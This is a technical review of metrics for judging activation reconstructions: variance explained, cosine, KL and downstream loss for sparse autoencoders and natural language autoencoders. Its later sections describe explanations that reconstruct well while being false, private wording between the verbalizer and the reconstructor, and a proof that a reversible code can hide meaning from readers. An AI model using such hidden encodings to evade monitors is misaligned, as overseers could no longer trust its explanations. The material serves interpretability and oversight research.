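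The reply is weaker for other models and other kinds of information. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the position average reduced the loss only to 4.44, so PC1 in that model varies in ways that matter beyond position. In Llama-3.1-8B, a linear model predicted how surprising the next token would be with an R² of 0.55 from the full activation, but only 0.19 without PC1. This is likely because PC1 marks the start of the text, where the next token is hard to guess.

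Reporting the error along PC1 next to the content error answers the objection, because a failure in either one is then visible. FVE alone does not distinguish the two poisons with equal error. It would be 0.86 if a tool made either poison's mistake on every token of that invented layer. The content error would be 0 for poison A, whose error lies along the dominant direction, and 1 for poison B, whose error lies outside it.

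### The reference population

The denominator of FVE depends on the set of activations used, so the same tool can score differently on different sets. Delisle and Tan scored one released SAE for layer 6 of Pythia-160M and found that its FVE fell from 97.6% on chunks of 128 tokens to 93.7% on 512 tokens and 88.1% on 2,049 tokens. FVE fell even though the SAE's content error also fell slightly, from 19.4% to 17.8%, because huge tokens are rarer in longer chunks, which makes the denominator smaller.

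A test set that mixes kinds of text also increases the total variance, which is the denominator in FVE. As with centred cosine, a tool can then raise its score by recognizing only the kind of text. If half of the variance lies between kinds, a tool that predicts the mean activation for each kind has an FVE of 0.5.

For a comparison between models, one has to decide whether to keep the reference fixed, as Blasi Núñez and colleagues did in their tests of NLAs on fine-tuned models. For each of four original models, they used 20 versions that others had fine-tuned to keep a secret word in a guessing game. Both the shift in activations and the change in the NLA's FVE are in units of the original model's variance:

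| Original model | Shift, game prompts | Change in FVE, game prompts | Shift, neutral prompts | Change in FVE, neutral prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.30 | +0.10 | 0.09 | +0.09 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.26 | −0.02 | 0.10 | +0.05 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.52 | −0.05 | 0.10 | +0.05 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.72 | −0.31 | 0.18 | −0.08 |

In the Llama result, the shift from fine-tuning and the drop in FVE are in the same units, so they can be compared directly. If the NLA had kept reconstructing the original model's activations, FVE should have fallen by roughly the size of the shift, 0.72. It fell by 0.31, so the NLA apparently captured part of the change.

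A fixed reference makes the gains for Qwen2.5-7B harder to explain. The NLA may describe the fine-tuned activations better, or fine-tuning may have made the activations more alike and so easier to guess. Suppose the variance fell from 1 to 0.7 and the error from 0.30 to 0.21. With the original variance in the denominator, FVE rises from 0.70 to 0.79. With the new variance, FVE stays at 0.70, and the NLA distinguishes activations no better than before.

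Refitting the reference for every model or prompt set has the opposite drawback. Prompts about a single game probably produce activations with less variance than a broad sample does, so the same absolute error gives a lower FVE. A fixed reference is better for testing whether errors are small compared with the usual differences between texts, and a refitted one for testing whether the tool can distinguish the activations in that set. FVE is worth computing with both references when fine-tuning or a narrow choice of prompts may have changed the variance.

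The reference also has to be large enough, because the mean of a small sample lies closer to the sample's own activations than the true mean does. With n independent activations, the expected mean squared distance to the sample mean is (n − 1)/n of the true variance, so ten activations give a denominator that is 10% too small on average. Tokens from the same text are not independent, so the effective sample is smaller than the token count.

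## Downstream loss: put the reconstruction back into the model

Squared error depends only on the size of an error, but a model's later layers respond strongly to errors in some directions and hardly at all in others. We can measure that response by replacing the activation with its reconstruction and checking how much the model's predictions change. This test can reveal failures that cosine similarity and FVE miss in anisotropic layers. However, it doesn't detect errors in parts of the activation that the model doesn't use on the test text, and a handful of tokens can determine the result.

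### Running the test

Researchers call replacing an activation with its reconstruction "patching". They run the model on the test text twice, once untouched and once patched, and store the next-token probabilities at every position in both runs.

Putting the original activations back through the same code should reproduce the untouched run exactly, which is worth checking before trusting the result. Zhang and Xin (2026), in *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, ran this check while trying to transfer activations from one language model to another. The model answered 8.84% of the questions correctly with or without the patch, so a bug in the patching code was unlikely to be why their other patches failed.

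The predictions can be compared by cross-entropy loss or by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. At each position,

KL = Σ p(t) log(p(t) / q(t))

where p(t) is the probability of token t in the untouched run, q(t) is its probability in the patched run, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. KL is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Cross-entropy uses only the probability of the token that actually comes next. Suppose three tokens have probabilities 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1 before patching and 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5 afterwards. If the first token comes next, the loss is unchanged, but the KL is 0.64. The loss can even fall if an error happens to favour the right token. KL is therefore the better test of whether the model still makes the same predictions, and loss is the better test of whether it still predicts the text well.

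### The baseline changes the spread, not the order

The formula for loss recovered also works with baselines other than zeros:

loss recovered = (L(base) − L(rebuilt)) / (L(base) − L(original))

where L(base) is the loss after replacing every activation with something uninformative, such as a vector of zeros (the zero baseline) or the layer mean (the mean baseline). Suppose the untouched model has a loss of 3.0, the zero baseline 12 and the mean baseline 7:

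| Reconstruction | Loss | Loss recovered, zero baseline | Loss recovered, mean baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 3.3 | 0.967 | 0.925 |
| Poisoned | 3.9 | 0.900 | 0.775 |

The mean baseline widens the gap between the two scores from 0.067 to 0.150, but it magnifies random noise by the same factor. It can't change the order of the scores, because both versions of the score are linear functions of the same loss. The poisoned reconstruction raises the model's perplexity (the exponential of the loss) from 20 to 49, yet its score with the zero baseline is 0.900, which looks acceptable.

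Averaging scores over layers can change how tools rank. Suppose the baseline loss is 9 above the original loss at one layer and 4 above it at another. Tool A raises the loss by 0.9 at the first layer and 0.1 at the second, and tool B raises it by 0.3 and 0.5. Tool A has the higher average score, 0.94 against 0.92, although it raises the loss more in total, by 1.0 against 0.8. Publishing the raw losses next to the ratio lets readers check for this.

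Massive activations create a further problem for the mean baseline. If the baseline run replaces the first token's massive activation, much of the increase in loss may come from removing a constant the model depends on. Reconstructing that constant then raises a tool's score. Leaving tokens with massive activations untouched in every run, including the baseline, gives a stricter scale.

### Why equal errors do unequal damage

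For a small error e, the change in loss at an activation x is approximately

L(x + e) − L(x) ≈ g · e + ½ eᵀHe

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation and H is the matrix of its second derivatives. An error along g changes the loss quickly, while an error at right angles to g affects it only through the second term. Squared error contains neither g nor H. If the model is most sensitive to directions with little variance, a reconstruction can have a high FVE and still do a lot of damage.

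The first term can be positive or negative, so it partly cancels over many tokens unless the errors tend to line up with the gradient. KL has no first-order term at all, because it has its minimum, zero, where the error is zero. For small errors,

KL ≈ ½ eᵀGe, with G = Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J

where J describes how each logit (a token's score before conversion to a probability) changes with the activation, and p is the vector of next-token probabilities. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, derive G by carrying the Fisher information metric, a standard way to measure distances between probability distributions, back from the model's output to the layer. They note that an SAE trained on ordinary squared error need not preserve distances under G, though they do not compute G in their experiments.

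A case with two possible tokens shows how the weighting works. Each token has probability 0.5, and an error of length 0.4 lies along a direction that changes the difference between their logits by 2 per unit. The error therefore changes the difference by 0.8, which gives a KL of about 0.08. An equally long error along a direction with a tenth of that effect gives a KL of 0.0008. The KL is also smaller when the prediction is more certain. If the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01, the first error gives a KL of about 0.003.

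G differs from token to token, and the approximation fails for large errors. Patching avoids both problems by measuring the actual KL. The formula is more useful for explaining why scores disagree, or for designing a training objective that penalizes harmful errors more.

Errors in length are often less harmful than their squared error suggests, because each block rescales its input. In *Size Doesn't Matter*, Naihin and Stambler (2026) exchanged either the directions or the lengths of activations between random pairs of tokens. Exchanging directions produced 219 times as much KL as exchanging lengths did. Part of this difference may arise because exchanging directions moves the activations farther. If two activations are at right angles and differ in length by 10%, exchanging their directions moves each about 14 times as far as exchanging their lengths does. If KL is proportional to squared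 distance, that alone would produce about 200 times as much KL.

### Equal error can preserve different information

The same ambiguity affects anyone who trains a classifier on reconstructed activations. In *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, Deshpande (2026) proves that two reconstructions can have the same squared error and sparsity but preserve different linear readouts. A linear readout here is a regression that predicts a label from the activation, with a penalty on large weights.

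Two reconstructions with the same squared error and sparsity can affect a readout's predictions differently. Suppose the original activations are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Reconstruction A stretches the first to (1.5, 0) and leaves the second unchanged, while reconstruction B leaves the first unchanged and stretches the second to (0, 1.5). Both have a total squared error of 0.25 and need only one active feature per activation. If we fit a readout with a moderate penalty to a label that is 1 for the first activation and 0 for the second, it predicts 0.50 for the first activation when trained on the originals or on B, but 0.69 when trained on A. If the label marks the second activation instead, only B changes the prediction.

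The proposition holds for every penalty strength. The two reconstructions also have the same average distortion over all possible labels, so no single average can determine which is better for a particular label. The proposition applies to readouts fitted separately to each set of activations, whereas patching tests the model's own later layers, whose weights stay fixed.

### More variance explained, worse predictions

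In February 2026, the research log *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* described such a conflict in a comparison of two Pythia models. With eight active features per token, SAEs on a middle layer explained 80.7% of the variance in Pythia-70M and 96.1% in Pythia-410M. Yet patching in the reconstructions raised the loss by 66% in the smaller model and by 77% in the larger one. The larger model scored better on FVE and worse on loss at all six sparsity levels, from 8 to 256 active features.

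The log's loss score is 2 − L(rebuilt)/L(original), so it is 1 when the loss is unchanged and 0 when the loss doubles. It has no uninformative baseline and is not comparable with loss recovered. A separate set of runs, again with eight active features, added a third model:

| Model | FVE | Cosine similarity | Error length ÷ activation length | Loss score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.810 | 0.856 | 0.506 | 0.372 |
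| Pythia-160M | 0.907 | 0.869 | 0.485 | 0.331 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.961 | 0.809 | 0.574 | 0.269 |

FVE is misleading here because it divides the error by the variance. In the original runs, squared error per token was almost four times as large in Pythia-410M as in Pythia-70M (161 against 44), but the variance was 18 times as large. The participation ratio of 1.18 at the larger model's layer implies that PC1 held about 92% of that variance. If the SAE reconstructed PC1 well, its content error was roughly 49%, compared with at most 39% for the smaller model, and this ordering agrees with the loss.

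Cosine similarity and relative error also put Pythia-410M last but, unlike the loss, they rank Pythia-160M above Pythia-70M. The confidence intervals of all three loss scores overlap, so the full order by loss is uncertain.

Later runs weakened the idea that larger models are inherently harder to reconstruct. The original SAEs had trained on only 10 million tokens, and many of their features never became active. With 100 million tokens and 32 active features, the order reversed, with Pythia-410M reaching a loss score of 0.920 and Pythia-70M 0.898. With eight features, where the original gap was widest, the log includes a longer run only for Pythia-70M. Its loss score rose from 0.340 to 0.670 after 50 million tokens, while its FVE rose only from 0.807 to 0.863.

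The original SAEs were still undertrained, and the worse one had the higher FVE. Someone who checked only FVE would have seen 0.96 and accepted an SAE that raised the model's loss by three quarters.

### Patching several layers at once

Patching several layers also requires choosing what input each SAE receives. With clean inputs, each SAE reconstructs the activation from the unpatched run. In sequential patching, each SAE receives the activation computed after earlier layers have been patched, so errors can build up from layer to layer.

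*ReSAE* compared residualized SAEs with ordinary SAEs on layers 0, 6, 12 and 18 of Pythia-1.4B. Residualized SAEs learn only the part of a layer's activation that a linear map can't predict from the previous selected layer. To rebuild the full activation, the method applies the map to the previous reconstruction and adds the new SAE's output. Residualized SAEs explained 78–86% of the variance, depending on sparsity, compared with 82–90% for ordinary SAEs. But with clean inputs, the residualized SAEs gave a lower loss at every sparsity level. Their lowest loss was 2.398, compared with 2.260 for the untouched model.

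The clean-input result is less relevant to multi-layer patching than it seems. Replacing every token's activation at layer 18 with a reconstruction from the unpatched run removes any effect of the earlier patches on the output, so the loss depends only on the layer-18 reconstruction. The residualized version also combines features from all four SAEs, so it can use up to four times as many active features as the ordinary one.

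Sequential patching does test how the layers work together. In that test, ordinary SAEs did better when very few features were active, while residualized SAEs did better with 160 or 320 active features per layer. Papers that report multi-layer losses should give the total number of active features next to them, whichever method they use.

### A cosine of 0.97 and almost no correct answers

The activation-transfer study provides a more extreme disagreement. Zhang and Xin trained a linear map to predict the layer-16 activations of Pythia-410M from the layer-8 activations of Pythia-160M when both models read the same question. After the target activations had been scaled to length one, the predictions reached an average cosine of 0.974 and an R² of 0.88. The predictions then replaced the larger model's own activations on 396 questions that required combining several facts:

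| Activations in Pythia-410M | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Untouched | 8.8% |
| Original activations put back | 8.8% |
| Predicted activations, rescaled to the right length | 0.8% |
| Predicted activations, not rescaled | 0.3% |
| Predicted activations from another question | 0.6% |
| Random vectors of the right length | 0.0% |

Adding a small amount of the predicted activation to the original, instead of replacing it, gave at most 9.3%, which was within the noise. Zhang and Xin stress that the transfer brought no improvement, but the damage from replacement matters more for judging reconstructions, because even a perfect prediction of the larger model's own activations would only have reproduced the 8.8%. The model lost nearly all its correct answers even though the cosine was 0.974, and the wrong length of the predicted activations explained little of the loss.

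Downstream scores can also saturate, in this case near the bottom of the scale. Predictions for the right question scored barely better than predictions for another question, so the test was poor at separating matching reconstructions from mismatched ones. The untouched model's low accuracy left little room for differences. Replacing only part of each activation preserved more of the model's ability, with 4.9% of answers correct. KL would have measured changes in the model's output probabilities even when the final answer stayed wrong.

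### Are SAE errors worse than random ones?

Wes Gurnee gave an early warning about reconstruction scores in 2024, finding that SAE errors damaged the model's predictions more than random errors of the same length did. Both kinds of error had the same squared error, so squared error alone could not predict the damage.

The gap depended on the choice of random error. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) report in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* that it disappeared in follow-up work that used differences between two real activations as the random errors. Evenly drawn errors are too harmless to be a fair baseline, just as evenly drawn random vectors were for the graded set.

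Stefan later questioned a related result in the GPT-2 report. In those experiments, pushing an activation towards another real activation changed the predictions sooner than pushing it towards a random vector with matching mean and covariance. After a September 2024 follow-up, Stefan thought baseline effects might explain much of the difference.

Engels and colleagues also tested whether some parts of an SAE's error are more harmful than others. They split the error into a linear part, which a linear map can predict from the original activation, and a remainder. In Gemma-2-9B, they added each part back to the reconstruction separately and measured how much of the increase in cross-entropy this removed. Each part removed a share roughly proportional to its size, though the linear part may have removed slightly more.

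That result supports squared error as a rough guide in some settings, but it comes from SAEs on one layer. The regressions behind the split also used only tokens after position 200, which left out the huge activations near the start. Errors of the same size can raise the model's loss by different amounts, but the errors that real tools make do not always differ enough for this to matter.

### Equal predictions, different features

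Two SAEs can perform equally well on reconstruction and downstream loss but differ greatly in how useful their features are. An ordinary SAE scores each feature by its dot product with the activation, so a long activation raises the scores of all features that point in roughly the same direction. Naihin and Stambler replaced the dot product with a cosine multiplied by a learned power of the activation's length. The learned power was small, so length had little influence.

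At layer 18 of Qwen3-8B, the cosine and ordinary SAEs both had an FVE of about 0.77. Their normalized cross-entropy scores ranged only from 0.991 to 0.993, and their KL scores from 0.984 to 0.985. But when a classifier could use just one feature, its average accuracy over eight tasks was 81.3% with the best cosine SAE and 66.7% with the ordinary one. The ordinary SAE did better only on sentiment. Patching uses only the sum of the active features, so the cross-entropy and KL scores cannot show whether those features match concepts that people recognize.

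The averages also hid a serious failure. On the quarter of tokens with the longest activations, the ordinary SAE in one run had an FVE of −184, and its reconstructions were 9.5 times too long. The pooled FVE cannot be 0.77 over the same tokens, so the two FVEs must have been computed on different tokens or averaged differently. Scoring short and long activations separately would reveal the failure however the scores are averaged.

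The results of Karvonen and colleagues for seven SAE designs on Gemma-2-2B show where the usual scores and the practical tests part. With fewer than 100 active features, loss recovered separated the designs clearly. Between 100 and 500, most scored about the same. The rankings often changed on other tests:

- Matryoshka SAEs, which learn nested dictionaries from coarse features to fine ones, had lower loss recovered than two simpler designs. They did best on five of the eight measures at the usual sparsity levels.
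- ReLU SAEs, the oldest design, had the worst loss recovered. With more than 200 active features, though, the largest of them gave the best results when a classifier could use only one feature.
- Larger dictionaries generally improved loss recovered. In most designs, they also worsened feature absorption, in which a general feature such as "starts with S" fails on some words because more specific features have taken over.

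Some of these advantages depend on the model. The Matryoshka design's lead in removing a misleading correlation from a classifier did not appear in Pythia-160M, perhaps because a small model represents the relevant concepts less clearly.

### Information the next token does not need

Suppose an activation at the word "Lyon" contains the date a railway opened, but the next few words are about the station's architecture. A reconstruction can drop the date without changing the loss. The loss also can't measure whether a reconstruction keeps information stored for much later if the text ends before the model uses it.

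Deshpande found a case where average KL hid damage to a specific task. The study trained SAEs on GPT-2 to preserve linear readouts as well as minimize squared error. On 2,048 passages of web text, these SAEs had 1–3% lower KL than ordinary ones in all three pairs of training runs. But on a task where the model has to choose the right one of two names to complete a sentence, accuracy was 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points lower, again in all three pairs.

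The remedy is to test on text that requires the relevant information. For a flipped fact, the text could continue with a question about it, and the score would be the change in the probability of the correct answer. The test works only if the model gets the answer from the patched activation. If the fact also appears in other tokens, attention may retrieve it from there instead.

### Small errors and sink tokens

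Downstream scores can be nearly flat for small errors. Stefan's rotations had to reach about 40°, a cosine of 0.77, to affect GPT-2's predictions. If reconstruction errors behaved like those random rotations, KL would barely help rank reconstructions with cosines between 0.77 and 1, although their squared errors would differ widely. The experiments changed only the last token of ten-token texts, near the start of the model, so the range may be narrower elsewhere. A flat KL may be good news for someone who wants to preserve the model's behaviour, but it doesn't show that the reconstruction kept the details.

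The opposite problem arises at attention sinks. Many later tokens attend to the first token, so a bad reconstruction of its activation can raise the loss throughout the text. A tool that reconstructs ordinary tokens perfectly but returns the layer mean for the first token might score worse than one that loses a third of the content everywhere else. The low score correctly reflects the damage to predictions, but it doesn't measure how well the tool reconstructs ordinary tokens.

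Three patched runs separate the two kinds of failure: one replaces all tokens, one only ordinary tokens, and one only huge tokens. The median KL per position is also worth reporting, because a few positions with very large changes can dominate the mean.

### The cost of patching an NLA

This test adds little compute for an SAE, since each reconstruction takes little more than two matrix multiplications. An NLA has to generate an explanation for every activation, which takes about 500 tokens according to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues. The Pythia log's test set had 200 texts of 256 tokens each, so patching all of those activations with an NLA would require generating about 25.6 million tokens.

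A version that takes less compute patches one token per text and measures KL at that position and the ones that follow. Its results are not comparable with those from patching every token, because all the other tokens keep their original activations. Later layers may recover the missing information from them, and the damage will look smaller than if the whole layer had been replaced.

A patch at one token can be hard to interpret. In the rhyming experiment on Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also replaced the activation at the line break with the reconstruction from the edited "mouse" explanation, rescaled to the original length. The model's behaviour did not change, even though the edit contained information the model could use: adding the scaled difference had often changed the rhyme.

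In Claude Haiku 3.5, the same direct replacement consistently produced "mouse". The NLA for Haiku 3.5 read from the layer where earlier research had located the rhyme planning. For Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the plan may matter more at another layer, be spread over several tokens, or be imperfectly reconstructed. A failed patch at one token and one layer can't distinguish between these explanations, so it is weak evidence that the reconstruction is bad. Patching neighbouring tokens and layers would help tell them apart.

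## When the reconstruction comes from false text

An NLA can reconstruct an activation well from an explanation that is mostly false. Every score described so far compares the reconstruction with the activation, either directly or through the model's predictions, without using the explanation. If a true and a false explanation produce the same vector, they get the same cosine, FVE, content error and downstream loss, whatever the layer's geometry. Telling them apart requires testing their individual claims.

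### Why the objective permits it

The verbalizer's reward depends only on the squared error between the activation and its reconstruction. Suppose a verbalizer writes "JavaScript" whenever the activation concerns Python, and "Python" whenever it concerns JavaScript. If the reconstructor has learned the same swap, the two mistakes cancel and the pair gets as high a reward as a truthful one.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* proves the general case. Let V be the verbalizer, R the reconstructor and σ any reversible rule that replaces each possible text with another. If the verbalizer applies σ to everything it writes and the reconstructor undoes it, then

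(R ∘ σ⁻¹) ∘ (σ ∘ V) = R ∘ V

Swapping the explanations leaves the round trip and every score computed from it unchanged, but anyone who reads the new explanations at face value gets different claims. So even a perfect reconstruction score can't guarantee that the text is true. The proof doesn't show that training produces such swaps, and truth and reconstruction could still be correlated among the NLAs people actually train.

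Training can remove text that doesn't help reconstruction. Michael Zhang and Alex Turner, whose NLA trained on deliberately false descriptions was mentioned at the start, also added "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every warm-start description. The sentence disappeared from the NLA's explanations within 100 iterations, about 12% of the way through reinforcement learning. Explanations were limited to 150 tokens, and a sentence that is the same for every activation uses up tokens without helping the reconstructor. A false claim that varies with the activation can help, so training may preserve it.

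### An NLA that started from falsehoods

In the main experiment, Zhang and Turner had Claude identify which features of a text would help predict the next token, then state related nonsense instead. One text advertised a workshop on arpilleras, a Latin American textile art, and Claude's description said the craft came from fourteenth-century Portuguese fishing villages.

Zhang and Turner trained one NLA for Qwen2.5-7B from such descriptions and another from normal ones. Claude Opus 4.8 then split the explanations of 1,000 new texts into claims and checked each claim against its text. They call a claim "plausible" if it is true of the text, because nobody can check it against the model's computation.

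| | Normal start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructor's FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Final FVE of the NLA | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The two NLAs reached nearly equal final FVEs, although one made about ten times as many plausible claims as the other. But over 90% of the normal NLA's claims were also implausible, and their plausibility fell during reinforcement learning, so the experiment does not compare a truthful NLA with a false one.

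Zhang and Turner suggest that a few true fragments may be enough for reconstruction. Even when told to make every statement false, Claude almost always quoted the end of the text correctly, and an activation depends heavily on its own token. In a side experiment, they trained an NLA on only the final paragraph of each normal description, which describes the last token, and it reached an FVE of 0.67. Information about the end of the text is therefore nearly enough for the usual score. But these paragraphs can also reveal the topic, and they came from descriptions that were not false. A more direct test would be to delete the quoted token from the false NLA's explanations and measure how far FVE falls.

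They also suggest that false details can still convey a text's theme. The false NLA described an article on resistance training as a book on exercise, which was wrong about the book but right about the exercise. The reconstructor could also learn subtler patterns, since Claude may invent different falsehoods for different kinds of text. Zhang and Turner did not measure how much either kind of information contributes.

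A quick follow-up experiment suggests that many styles of text can support reconstruction. Before reinforcement learning, the verbalizer was trained to quote the last 64 tokens. The finished NLA wrote loose imitations of the source texts, often with the right tone but the wrong details, and its FVE of 0.67 matched that of a new baseline.

The small scale of these experiments does not seem to explain the low share of true claims. All these NLAs were for one small model, and the main experiment used a fifth of the documents in the standard recipe. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) had a judge model check the claims of four released NLAs against their source texts. For the Qwen2.5-7B NLA, the text contradicted or failed to support 92.6% of claims, which agrees well with Zhang and Turner's result. The figure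 was 83% for Gemma-3-12B and 76% for both Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B.

### Flipping 1,517 claims

A low share of true claims leaves open which claims the reconstruction depends on. Dingeto measured this for the released layer-20 NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. A language model picked out 1,517 specific claims from explanations of web texts, and an editing model flipped them one at a time. The effect of each claim is

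drop = score(explanation) − score(explanation with the claim flipped)

where the score is the floor-normalized centred cosine. Its average was 0.84, but very few claims affected it:

| Minimum drop | Share of claims | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 4.2% | 3.2–5.2% |
| 0.05 | 2.1% | 1.5–2.9% |
| 0.10 | 1.6% | 1.0–2.2% |

At the middle threshold, the reconstruction depended on about 32 of the 1,517 claims. It still depended on the explanation's words as a whole, since masking the content words lowered the score to 0.04. Paraphrasing the explanation lowered it only to 0.75. Dingeto concludes that the score comes from the gist of the explanation.

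The 2% is a lower bound, because the reconstructor can miss information that is certainly in the activation. In one control, Dingeto added candidate topics to explanations and ranked them by reconstruction score. This recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Repetition probably hides some claims as well. If an explanation mentions a fact twice and the editor flips only one mention, the reconstructor can still use the other.

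The figure also looks less damning if few of the audited claims were true. If they were as unreliable as those that Lek and colleagues checked, only about 7% were true. A perfect reconstructor, one that responded to every true claim and no false one, would then score about 7%, not 100%.

Part of the problem may lie in the activation. For 316 false claims, Dingeto applied the model's output layer to intermediate activations and checked whether the correct word was among the top 50 predictions. It was in 0.6% of cases at the layer the NLA reads, and in 10.1% at the best later layer. Reading a later layer might help somewhat, but most of these details seem hard to recover at any layer.

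### Evidence that explanations become more informative

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion about NLAs for three Claude models. They gave a grader only the explanations on five tasks with known answers, and found that it did better as FVE rose during training. Some gains were small, such as the rise in classification accuracy for Opus 4.6 from 83% to 86%.

They also studied false claims directly. Claude Haiku 4.5 extracted checkable claims from the Opus 4.6 NLA's explanations and checked each against the source text. According to Zhang and Turner's summary of the results, 64% of claims about themes were true, compared with 28% about entities such as people and 24% about details. That NLA had an FVE of only 0.61, while the Qwen NLA, whose claims were true much less often, had an FVE of 0.70.

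Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then deleted claims one by one and rebuilt the activation. On average, deleting a true claim increased the squared error more than deleting a false one. Deleting a false claim related to the text also increased the error more than deleting an unrelated one, which fits the idea that false details can still convey the text's themes. Both differences were noisy, so they consider the reconstructor only a weak check on any single claim. Claims that also appeared in the explanations of nearby tokens were more likely to be true.

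These results are compatible with Dingeto's, because deleting a claim removes more information than flipping it does. Suppose an explanation includes the claim that a text mentions the Korean king Jungjong. Deleting the claim removes both the name and the hint that the text is about Korean history. Changing the name to that of another Korean king preserves the hint. A reconstructor that relies on themes would be affected by the deletion but hardly by the flip.

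Explanations can become more informative and less truthful at the same time. Lek and colleagues tracked both properties while retraining NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B. To measure informativeness, they asked a judge a question about a text and gave it either the text's own explanation or the explanation of a similar text with a different answer. The log-probability of the correct answer was 0.6–1.1 nats higher with the text's own explanation after the warm start, and 1.2–2.4 nats higher within a few hundred updates. An index combining unsupported claims and writing defects also rose, and its correlation with FVE was between 0.78 and 0.96.

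In one example, a text says that Jonn Hart is a stage name and that the singer's real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation gives several invented names, including Kristopher Ellis, but it correctly conveys that the text is about to reveal someone's real name.

Any two quantities that rise during training will correlate, so the correlations do not prove that better reconstruction requires more false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat as their NLAs trained. The difference in results could come from the models, the judges or the training data.

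The form of the reward also seems to matter. Lek and colleagues point out that the usual objective rewards an explanation only for what it reveals about the average of the activations it could describe. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. An explanation that rules out up and down is informative, but the average of left and right is still zero, so the best possible error does not improve.

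Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and rewards explanations that help remove the noise. In the example, a noisy vector between right and up becomes easy to interpret once the text rules out up. Flow-NLA reduced the share of unsupported or contradicted claims from 84% to 72% for Qwen and from 78% to 61% for Gemma, and the explanations remained about as useful. Most claims were still unsupported or contradicted, and the new reward doesn't test whether claims are true either.

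### Wording that only the original pair understands

If flipping a claim lowers the score, the reconstruction depends on that claim, but the claim may still be false. Dingeto separated dependence from truth using the template stories described earlier, in which every fact is known. Under standard training, the NLAs for these small models scored 0.71 to 0.86 on average, even though they confidently stated a value for every slot, including the activity and ending, which the activation could not contain.

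In all five training runs, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private wording, meaning false words that the reconstruction depended on. Where this happened, the share of claims that affected the reconstruction exceeded the share that were true by 30 to 80 percentage points.

An independently trained reconstructor can expose such wording. It wasn't trained on this verbalizer's explanations, so it can't have learned a special meaning that "market" has taken on within the original pair. When Dingeto swapped in such a reconstructor, the share of claims with a real drop in the affected slots fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True claims still had an effect, so the new reconstructor wasn't simply worse at using explanations. A reconstructor trained on differently phrased descriptions gave nearly the same result.

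The evidence on private wording in real NLAs is mixed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased explanations, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. FVE fell only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training, so a code hidden in phrasing or word order is unlikely. The tests can't rule out a code at the level of claims, because a pair that uses "JavaScript" to mean Python would still do so in French.

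*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* swapped the reconstructors of the released Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B NLAs. It rebuilt one vector from the explanation and one from each candidate account of the conversation, then compared these vectors with each other. It did not compare them with the original activation because a reconstructor for another model produces vectors in that model's activation space.

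On Qwen's explanations, the two reconstructors closed nearly the same share of the gap to a perfect ranking, differing by 0.3 percentage points with an interval of about 7 points either way. On Gemma's explanations, Gemma's own reconstructor did 12 points better, which suggests some private convention. But it did 18 points worse when a paraphrase replaced the true account, and the study does not explain this reversal. Both NLAs had trouble separating true accounts from slightly altered ones, so private wording is probably not the main cause.

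### Testing one claim

Together, these studies suggest a procedure for testing a claim in an explanation:

1. **Check the text first.** If the claim is about the text, read the text. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, a language model with the transcript closed 92–100% of the gap to a perfect ranking of true and altered accounts. With only the explanation, it closed about 12% for Qwen and 25% for Gemma. The remaining steps show whether the activation appears to contain the fact, and they are most useful for claims that the text can't settle.
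2. **Flip the claim and rebuild.** Change every mention of it and compute the drop. Masking the claim's words with neutral filler is a cheaper substitute that needs no editing model. It agreed almost perfectly with flipping in Dingeto's comparison (AUC 0.997).
3. **Measure the noise.** Make edits that should have no effect and record how far the score moves anyway. For the Qwen NLA, 95% of such edits moved it by less than 0.017. When testing many claims, the threshold should be well above that level. If the noise is symmetric, 2.5% of irrelevant flips would produce a larger drop, or about 38 in 1,517, which is more than the 32 claims that passed the threshold of 0.05.
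4. **Repeat with an independent reconstructor.** It should work on the same model and layer but never have trained on this verbalizer's explanations. A copy of the reconstructor saved after the warm start is a convenient candidate, because it has learned only from another model's descriptions. It will be less accurate, so its drop for the suspect claim should be compared with its drops for claims known to be true.
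5. **Check with a probe.** Train one on activations for which the fact is known, then compare its prediction with the claim.

One of Dingeto's stories shows why a single flip is not enough. Mia is in a forest with a compass. After the token that supplies the activation, she juggles and finds a bead. In the NLA's explanation, Mia is at the market with a mirror, and she later paints and finds a shell. This explanation has a reconstruction score of 0.94.

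| Claim | True? | Drop when flipped | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mia | Yes | 0.01 | Correct, but the reconstruction barely depends on it |
| Market | No | 0.10 | Probably private wording |
| Mirror | No | 0.11 | Probably private wording |
| Paint | No | 0.14 | Private wording, since the activity comes later |
| Shell | No | 0.00 | A guess that the reconstructor does not use |

An auditor who used a threshold of 0.05 and took every drop as a sign of truth would accept three false claims and reject the only true one. In the clearest case, "paint", the activation can't contain the activity, so the word must convey something else to the reconstructor. A fact from later in the story is therefore a safe negative control only if the reconstructor is independent.

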